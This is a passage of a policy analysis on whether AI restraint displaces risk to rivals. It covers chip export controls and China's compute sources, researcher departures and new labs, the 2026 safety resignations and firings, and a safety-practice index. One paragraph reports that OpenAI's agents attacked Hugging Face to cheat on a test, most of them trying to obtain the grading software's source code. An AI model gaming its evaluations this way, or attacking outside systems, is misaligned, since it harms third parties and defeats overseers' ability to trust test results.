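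Customers will still want to buy capable AI models during a pause, so rivals have a lasting reason to supply them. There is no such demand for a hazardous experiment that one researcher wanted to run out of curiosity, so if a company forbids it, perhaps nobody else will run it.

The two Lojack programmes suggest that it also matters whether others can see who is protected. A publicly announced AI pause is like the Mexican programme, because rivals and customers know which company has stopped. Surprise safety inspections would be closer to the American one if any developer might be next, since even developers who were never inspected would have a reason to be careful. But developers outside the inspectors' jurisdiction would know they could not be inspected, just as the Mexican thieves knew which states had no Lojack.

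## Export controls and computing moved abroad

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts can count chips, at least roughly, so these controls offer the best chance so far to estimate a leakage rate for AI itself.

### What the controls restrict

The first rule set limits on a chip's arithmetic speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, then made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, and in October 2023 the government restricted those too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200 but enough memory bandwidth to run trained models well. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the government required a licence for them in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

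The United States lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then limited H20 imports. In January 2026 the United States eased its policy on the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

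Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to a company with headquarters in China. Exporters also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass bills by the end of the year that would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

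The controls are mainly meant to secure a strategic advantage. The Senate Banking Committee called its December hearing on them "Protecting America's AI Advantage", and Nvidia's chief executive told the committee in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America "must win the global AI competition". The November rule also mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, which are part of total risk. But if American companies used the withheld chips for equally dangerous work, the controls could achieve their main aim by widening the American lead without lowering total risk.

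### Where China's computing comes from

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated how much AI computing Chinese companies had obtained through each route by about the end of 2025. It measured computing in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
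| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips in other countries, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The total is about 2.8 million, compared with some 20 million sold worldwide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the article estimates that these uses need about 560,000 H100-equivalents, then multiplies by five on the assumption that a fifth of all chips are working at any moment. If the true share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and if it were 30%, the total would be 1.9 million.

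### Renting and building abroad

Renting is probably the largest source and certainly the hardest to measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Chinese company Tencent had also agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to nearly 40,000 H100s, through a Japanese provider. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

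ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these distant computers for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. One reader objected that the delay shouldn't matter much for training, and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The training Carnegie describes suggests the reader is right.

All this was legal because the controls covered selling chips, not renting time on them. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the government, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The November rule goes much further by requiring data centres that already supply significant computing to Chinese companies to obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 or face restrictions on future chips. It exempts the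 recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Officials will decide each application separately, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences they grant.

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators also asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting them. McGuire called Huang's answers to this question evasive.

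The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It puts smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One part of the calculation counts the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, then scales up the count by assuming that about a quarter of cases come to light. This gives a median of 530,000. Another part multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each, which gives a median of 700,000.

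Two cases make up nearly 90% of the documented computing power in the first calculation. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia located. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Without the Megaspeed case, the documented total would fall by about 40%.

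Customs records offer an independent check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling worth billions of dollars.

### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The gap in usable computing power may be even larger, because Huawei's software is less mature and gets less out of each chip.

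Memory is the main bottleneck in China's AI chip production, because the chips need stacks of fast memory that Chinese manufacturers still make only in small quantities. Huawei relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory for many of the chips it made in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

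### More work from each chip

Developers short of chips have a strong reason to use them more efficiently. Gomes cites DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose Chinese developer released the weights in January 2025. R1 seemed to rival the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and Gomes takes this as evidence that export controls alone can't stop developers from building very capable models.

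DeepSeek reported that training an earlier model, V3, took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. In its demand-side analysis, ChinaTalk raises that figure by half because it thinks Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate how much computing they use. The H800 was one of the chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule, so V3 shows what DeepSeek could do with chips that the controls at first allowed, but is weaker evidence of what a developer could do without them.

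A count of chips doesn't include gains in efficiency. If the controls pushed Chinese developers to find methods that got 20% more from each chip, that would be like adding 560,000 H100-equivalents to their 2.8 million. But DeepSeek publishes much of what it learns, so American developers could use the same methods. American data centres hold about 72% of the world's AI computing, or more than 14 million H100-equivalents, so a 20% gain there would be like adding almost 2.9 million. It is unclear how much of any such gain to attribute to the controls, because researchers everywhere were already trying to make training cheaper.

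### How much computing the controls denied

To estimate how many chips the controls denied Chinese companies, we have to guess how many they would have bought without the controls. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted places had recently provided 20 to 25% of its data centre revenue. That share might have fallen anyway as American companies increased their spending. In the middle case below, Chinese customers would have bought 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20% of the 20 million sold worldwide. They legally bought 0.46 million, so in this case the controls denied them about 3.5 million.

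Some of the renting and Chinese production would have happened without controls, because Chinese companies have customers in Southeast Asia and China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The controls may have caused between a quarter and three quarters of this activity, but those fractions are assumptions. All smuggling counts as recovery, at Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000.

| Millions of H100-equivalents, to the end of 2025 | Low recovery | Middle | High recovery |
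|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases without controls | 5.0 (25% of sales) | 4.0 (20%) | 3.0 (15%) |
| Denied by the controls | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of renting and Chinese production caused by controls | One quarter | One half | Three quarters |
| Recovered | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Recovered as a share of denied | 25% | 46% | 83% |

In the middle case, Chinese developers ended 2025 with about three fifths of the computing they would otherwise have had. Changing only the smuggling figure, from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's range, raises the middle result from 35% to 72%. The real recovery is probably somewhat lower than these percentages, since Chinese chips perform worse in practice than on paper and Nvidia won't service smuggled chips.

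The leakage rate L also has to include chips that Nvidia sold to other customers instead of to China. The think tank IFP points out that when factories can't keep up with demand, each chip sold to China means one fewer for buyers elsewhere. Keeping chips from China during a shortage therefore sends them to those buyers and doesn't reduce the number in the world.

If supply was that tight throughout, then in the middle case Chinese users got back about 1.2 million of the withheld 3.5 million through smuggling and extra renting, and other customers bought the remaining 2.4 million. The controls also led Chinese factories to make roughly 450,000 more, so the world ended up with more AI computing than it would have had without controls, and L was about 113%. If Nvidia had instead made fewer chips because it couldn't sell to China, L would be 46%. The truth is probably closer to the higher figure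 because chips were scarce for much of this period, although manufacturers can expand to meet demand over several years.

If L was 113%, the controls could still have lowered total risk by moving computing to more careful developers, but only if the other buyers were about a fifth safer per unit of computing than Chinese developers. In earlier examples, a careful developer held back and a less careful one gained. Supporters of chip controls think the United States is instead holding back less careful developers, to the benefit of more careful ones.

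### Work that foreign governments can still reach

A Chinese training run in Malaysia depends on the host government, the owner of the data centre and an American chip designer. Each can demand information or stop further supplies. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, and that Malaysia planned tighter rules in response. The November rule also relies on this dependence, because the data centres it threatens will want more American chips.

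Huawei runs a data centre on its own chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 by early 2028. No foreign host or chip supplier can interrupt the data centre's operation. Foreign governments can still slow the production of more chips, because Huawei needs imported memory, but they will lose that power too as Chinese memory makers expand.

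So far, foreign governments have used their reach mainly to find out who owns the chips rather than to check whether the models trained on them are safe. A Malaysian inspector can confirm that every server is in its rack without learning anything about the experiments running on them. Still, this reach lets governments ask about safety later, or use chip supply to enforce a pause. When restrictions push work out of sight, as Gomes warns, that work is more likely to run on Chinese-made chips than on rented ones.

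The November rule could therefore reduce Chinese companies' computing at first and foreign influence over them later. Huawei's output for 2026 is smaller than the computing Chinese companies appear to rent abroad, so Huawei couldn't quickly replace the loss. But a company that loses a five-year contract in Malaysia has a good reason to order from Huawei and rewrite its software for Huawei's chips. Once it has paid for that work, it may not return to Nvidia even if the rules relax.

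### Slower progress or an independent industry

The best evidence that the controls slowed China's developers is the country's small share of the world's computing, even after all these substitutes. About 10% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026 has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Separate controls on chipmaking machines explain much of this, because they prevent SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from producing the densest circuits until at least the end of the decade.

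Chinese buyers have also behaved as though they were short of chips. They bought the weakened H20 in huge numbers, and smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price. ChinaTalk's analysis of demand concludes that China may have plenty of computing to run models, but not enough of its best chips to train the next generation quickly.

But the controls aren't the only reason for the gap in chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought far fewer chips than American companies even without them. The gap in models is also smaller than the gap in chips. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, even though they have many times more computing power.

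The opposing case, that controls sped up an independent supply chain, rests on how quickly Huawei grew once Nvidia's sales stopped. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that after the United States restricted the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing, at least on paper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

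China's chip factories are also expanding. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively expects SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. China's direct imports of American chipmaking tools fell by more than a third in 2025, but its tool imports from Singapore and Malaysia rose by more than twice the dollar amount of that drop, according to figures in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. American toolmakers have factories in both countries, so part of that shift may be ordinary business.

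Huang has made a version of this argument for years. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has an obvious interest in selling chips, but his argument may still be right.

One weakness in the argument is that memory supply limits Huawei's output more than demand does. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's return to China wouldn't reduce Huawei's output this year, and imports would add to China's total chip supply. Competition could still reduce Huawei's profits and its investment in later factories. Another weakness is that the Chinese government would have backed Huawei even without the controls, as it showed by limiting H20 imports after the United States had allowed them.

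Both arguments could be right about different years. The controls may leave Chinese developers with less computing power until 2028 or 2030 and with less need for American suppliers after that. Whether this lowers total risk depends on what developers and governments do with the extra years, and on how useful it would have been to be able to cut off the chip supply later.

### Data that would settle more of the question

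Investigators most need a record of where the chips are. McGuire wants them to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many went to each data centre in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to identify their customers to the government, which would replace the least certain number in its estimate. Someone would still have to find out what the chips were used for, because a Chinese firm may rent computing to recommend videos rather than to train a frontier model.

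To find out whether export controls create an independent Chinese chip industry, researchers would need dated records of orders and investment plans from Huawei, SMIC and China's memory makers. If orders or investment jumped beyond existing plans after October 2022, October 2023 or April 2025, that would suggest the controls caused some of the growth. Nvidia's brief return to China provides another test. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia shipped its first H200s there around August 2026. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November. If Huawei's orders fell during those months and then recovered, imports and Chinese chips are substitutes, and blocking imports encourages Chinese production. Steady orders would suggest that buyers added H200s to their Huawei purchases, although the period might be too short to change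 anyone's plans.

The February 2027 deadline offers a cleaner test of displacement. Researchers could record how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad before it, then track what happens to the work under contracts that end. Some of that work may move to Huawei's chips or to data centres in other countries, and some may stop. The shares would give a leakage rate for that one route, based on what developers did when they lost access.

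## Dismissals, resignations and the companies founded afterwards

A researcher who leaves a company takes knowledge that the company also keeps, whereas a chip can work in only one data centre at a time. The code stays behind, colleagues know most of the methods, and the company can usually hire a replacement. If the researcher starts similar work elsewhere, two organisations are doing what one did before, so the leakage rate, L, can be well above 1.

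A resignation in protest can cause displacement. Leaving to get rich doesn't count as displacement because the researcher isn't trying to restrain anyone, though the new company can add just as much to total risk. Such companies also indicate how readily investors would fund someone who left for another reason.

### Anthropic and the race it joined

Eleven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in early 2021, according to Pawar (2025). They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. Amodei has since said that they wanted to put safety at the centre of the work, and that people achieve more by pursuing their own vision with colleagues they trust than by arguing with someone else's.

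Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic and OpenAI now make the most capable AI systems, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Critics conclude that Anthropic's founders added a competitor and sped up the race they were worried about.

This is true only if there would have been less or slower frontier training without Anthropic. The founders' labour is weak evidence of that, since they would probably have kept improving models at OpenAI. The billions of dollars that Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic from 2023 are stronger evidence. Google might have spent its share on its own models, but Amazon had no frontier laboratory, so more of its money probably paid for training that would not otherwise have happened.

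Anthropic may also have made OpenAI hurry. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, but The Atlantic reported a year later that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, a careful company sped up a rival just by having a model it could release. OpenAI would surely have released a chatbot eventually, so ChatGPT may have come out only months earlier than it otherwise would have.

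Defenders reply that Anthropic raised safety standards across the industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had such frameworks by December 2025.

Anthropic deserves credit for these frameworks only if they would have come later or been weaker without it. An outside nonprofit, now called METR, had developed the idea, and most of the twelve companies published their frameworks only after governments got them to promise to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Still, governments could more easily ask for something a leading company had already done.

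Anthropic's research has also reached other developers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits Anthropic, among others, with work on filtering dangerous material out of training data. It also cites Anthropic's early release of a powerful model to selected defenders as an example of the staged release it recommends.

But some of the founders were already doing safety research at OpenAI and might have continued there. The more of their work would have happened anyway, the less Anthropic contributed to either the faster race or the better research. OpenAI also lost many of its most cautious people at once, and anyone defending Anthropic's founding has to count that as a harm.

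The evidence that Anthropic added activity is stronger than the evidence that it lowered risk. Anthropic trains frontier models, competes with other developers for customers and is one more company that would have to agree to any joint pause. The evidence that it lowered risk consists mainly of policies and research methods, and nobody has measured how many accidents these prevented. A method that made every developer's models slightly safer could still outweigh the harm from one more competitor, so the founding may have reduced total risk, but nobody has the estimate needed to show that it did.

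### When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and had a duty to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Within three days Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to set up a new AI laboratory under Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

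It is debatable whether OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman to reduce risk. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company during the dispute, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But the board was the main body able to slow OpenAI down on safety grounds, and its defeat showed how hard it would be to use that power.

Nobody moved to Microsoft, so there is no leakage rate to calculate, but it might have been high. The Dutch scientists who said they would consider moving abroad had no jobs arranged, whereas OpenAI's employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. OpenAI already trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to use much of its technology. The employees could have resumed similar work quickly, without the nonprofit board's oversight.

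Signing a letter is easy, however. A pending sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which gave many signatories a financial reason to want Altman back and the company intact. If the board had refused to bring him back, some would probably have stayed and others would have gone to different rivals, but the threat worked because the board couldn't be sure how many would leave.

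### What the leavers built

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Mira Murati, who was interim chief executive for two days after Altman's dismissal, started Thinking Machines in February 2025 with other former OpenAI staff.

They were among the first of many. Radical Ventures, which invests in such companies, counts more than 40 "neolabs" that together raised $40 billion in three years. Neolabs are research-led start-ups, mostly founded by scientists from leading laboratories. The table compares Anthropic with some of the main later companies.

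| Company | Founders | Stated reason | Money raised | Trains frontier models? | Published safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | Dario Amodei and ten others from OpenAI | Put safety at the centre | $124 million at first; public company since November 2026 | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| SSI (2024) | Sutskever (OpenAI), Gross, Levy | Build safe superintelligence and nothing else | $7 billion | Intends to; no model out by late August 2026 | Safety is the mission; no detailed policy known |
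| Thinking Machines (2025) | Murati and others from OpenAI | Build AI that people can adapt and own | $2 billion | Trains general models below the frontier | Outside testing and staged release; fuller framework promised |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta) | Current models lack a grasp of the real world | $1 billion | No; pursues a different approach | None known |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (Google DeepMind) | Reach superintelligence with methods from game-playing AI | $1.1 billion | Intends to | None known |
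| Mirendil (2026) | Behnam Neyshabur, Harsh Mehta (Anthropic) | Sell AI that improves AI | $1.2 billion | Unclear | None known |

SSI began as an attempt to stay out of the AI race. It promised to "scale in peace", with one goal and one product, and published no research for two years. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 SSI accepted an investment from Nvidia, which SSI said would multiply its computing power by ten within a year. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Avoiding frequent product launches may reduce misuse, but SSI will still need to run large experiments, and outsiders know less about them than about Anthropic's.

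Most of the other founders gave scientific or commercial reasons for leaving. According to TechCentral.ie, LeCun thinks today's models struggle with causality and reliable behaviour. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company, valued at $5 billion, wants to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. These companies add to AI activity, but it would be wrong to attribute them to an intervention.

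Mirendil is the clearest sign of how fast displacement could happen. Its founders left Anthropic after barely a year and raised $200 million to sell self-improving AI research to everyone (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). Five months later they raised another $1 billion from investors including Google (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). There is no sign that Anthropic had stopped them from doing this work. But if a cautious company did forbid its researchers to automate AI development, investors would evidently fund them to do it elsewhere.

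Raising money is easier than reaching the frontier. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that when the company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, it said that stronger open and closed models were available. Three members of its founding team had returned to OpenAI in January (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) relays a report that Weng was also returning to OpenAI, to work on AI systems that help build their successors. Staff who leave an AI company for a start-up can therefore be working for that company again within a year or two.

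Other people who left have moved away from general-purpose models. According to *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI researcher Miles Wang was in talks in July 2026 to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and DeepMind staff, develops laboratories that run themselves. Such departures slow frontier development a little if OpenAI doesn't fully replace the people who leave.

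### Data on where people go

The best-known figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio at DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

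These ratios don't prove that talent flows to the most careful company, though many people read them that way. A ratio of eight to one could mean eight people against one or 800 against 100, and it leaves out everyone who went anywhere else. OpenAI was also larger than Anthropic, so it had more people who could leave. And the engineers may have cared more about better pay or better models than about caution.

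The main route soon changed. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, a list that software compiled from news reports, contains about 50 moves by well-known researchers. More than half took place in June and July 2025, when Meta was assembling a superintelligence unit, and the most common route was from OpenAI to Meta, with 14 moves. The list misses people whom journalists don't write about. TalentProfile, a recruitment site, says that former OpenAI employees have joined more than 150 companies, and that only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines have taken more than 15 of them since 2023.

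Perhaps most of the well-known people who leave continue similar work at another large developer, while the rest go to a wide range of places. The most important gap for estimating risk is that none of these sources separates people who make models more capable from people who make them safer.

### How the three kinds of job differ

A deputy can take over from a chief executive the same afternoon, as Murati did at OpenAI in 2023. Removing a leader therefore changes total risk mainly by changing the company's direction. That requires a successor who wants the change and staff who will follow, and OpenAI's staff refused. A failed removal can even leave a leader more secure, with fewer critics on the board.

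When a researcher who improves models leaves, the company has a strong commercial reason to replace them quickly, because the vacancy may delay its next product. The loss can still matter if few people have the same skill, but then rivals will also want to hire the researcher.

A safety researcher's departure doesn't delay any products, so the company may leave the post empty or fill it with someone who objects less. Hardly any activity then moves to rivals, but the company's own work can become more hazardous.

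The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines. They are also the ones who would have complained most effectively, so their leaving can speed up the decline they were protesting against.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned within hours of each other, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, then joined Anthropic to do similar research. The departures may not have reduced safety research much overall, but OpenAI lost two senior people who could object to its plans, and Leike could no longer stop an OpenAI launch by objecting to it.

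It is hard to tell whether resignations like Leike's make a developer less careful or result from its becoming so. Leike resigned because he thought OpenAI was already becoming less careful, so any careless decision it made in the following year might have happened even if he had stayed. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, treat such resignations mainly as a symptom of warnings not reaching the people who make decisions.

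### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Anthropic can probably find someone else to do Coxon's work, so the direct effect of the resignation on its progress is likely to be small and brief.

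The indirect effect could be much larger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. NPR reported responses from lawmakers in both parties. Coxon hoped American companies would agree on the pace of development, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements more feasible. If the resignation helped cause Anthropic's delay in November, it did spread some restraint. But the attack and the employees' letter came first, and either might have been enough to cause the delay.

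In early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the company had thrived by trial and error but now needed the slow planning and layers of backup found in nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't outgrow its ability to manage them.

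That same week, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

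The researchers dispute this. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

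Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the researchers mishandled secrets that could help someone steal or copy a dangerous model, dismissing them may have reduced that risk. If they only told an evaluator what it needed to know, OpenAI punished them for doing a safety job properly. Either way, OpenAI lost three people who did safety work.

The effect on their colleagues depends on what those colleagues believe happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports the letter's claim that former colleagues became afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. This fear could matter more than the loss of three people. OpenAI first indicated that its agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of those involved were trying to get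 the grading software's source code. Investigators are less likely to discover such things if employees are afraid to talk to them.

### Whether cautious staff should leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who made modern AI possible, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects each company's claim that it alone would use powerful AI morally, since he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

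Bengio wants some of these people to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting as well as arguing, but an organisation like his does change the effect of leaving, because safety researchers who join it keep working on safety, while engineers stop helping the companies that are racing. Other leavers have set up similar groups. Former Google researchers have founded a nonprofit to keep humans involved in overseeing AI, according to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026).

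Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources the public doesn't have. Insiders can study models before release and notice when an official account leaves something out. Hubinger's support for Coxon attracted attention because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. A successor may also care less, as the colleague told Bernard Williams's chemist George.

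However, cautious employees who stay may still be ignored. Barkett and colleagues conclude that before the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, people inside raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. NASA launched anyway, and seven astronauts died. Because all three cases ended in disaster, they can't show how often internal warnings succeed, but they do show that careful employees need the authority to stop what they think is unsafe.

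Hirschman described another trap for officials who disagree with a policy. They may stay because they think things would be worse without them, and staying seems even more necessary as the policy gets worse. Meanwhile, their colleagues learn to discount their objections. Coxon described a similar attitude in AI companies, where people accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own part of it as safe as possible.

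Bengio's case for leaving is strongest for people who make models more capable. By staying, they speed up that work, and much of their influence comes from being useful to it. For safety researchers, the choice depends on whether the company acts on their findings and who would replace them. A researcher who has recently delayed a launch or secured access for an outside evaluator probably does more good by staying. If their reports change nothing, they have less to lose by leaving and can at least tell the public why they left.

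Employees may have more influence by threatening to leave together than by leaving one at a time. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023 before any of them had moved to Microsoft. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter didn't threaten to resign. If a large share of one company's researchers said they would leave unless it met a particular safety condition, managers would have to take the threat more seriously than another resignation, provided they believed the researchers wouldn't carry on the same work for a rival.

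## Whether the developers who gain are less cautious

Companies that decline to pause often say that their rivals are less careful, which would put the relative hazard, k, above 1. Whether they are right depends on which rivals gain their customers. If Anthropic stopped selling its newest models, most of its business customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google, which offer the closest substitutes, and some would switch to cheaper open models from China. Even if the Chinese developers are less careful than Anthropic, the company that gains most of its customers might not be.

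Outsiders can observe some parts of caution much better than others. Published safety frameworks and test results are easy to compare, laws are public, and anyone with access to a model can test how readily it helps with a crime. But companies choose whether to report many of their incidents, and they disclose very little about how well they protect their model weights from theft.

### How companies score on safety practices

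The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and each company's score is the average of its grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table shows four of the areas.

| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Risk assessment and testing | Current harms | Governance |
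|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C- |
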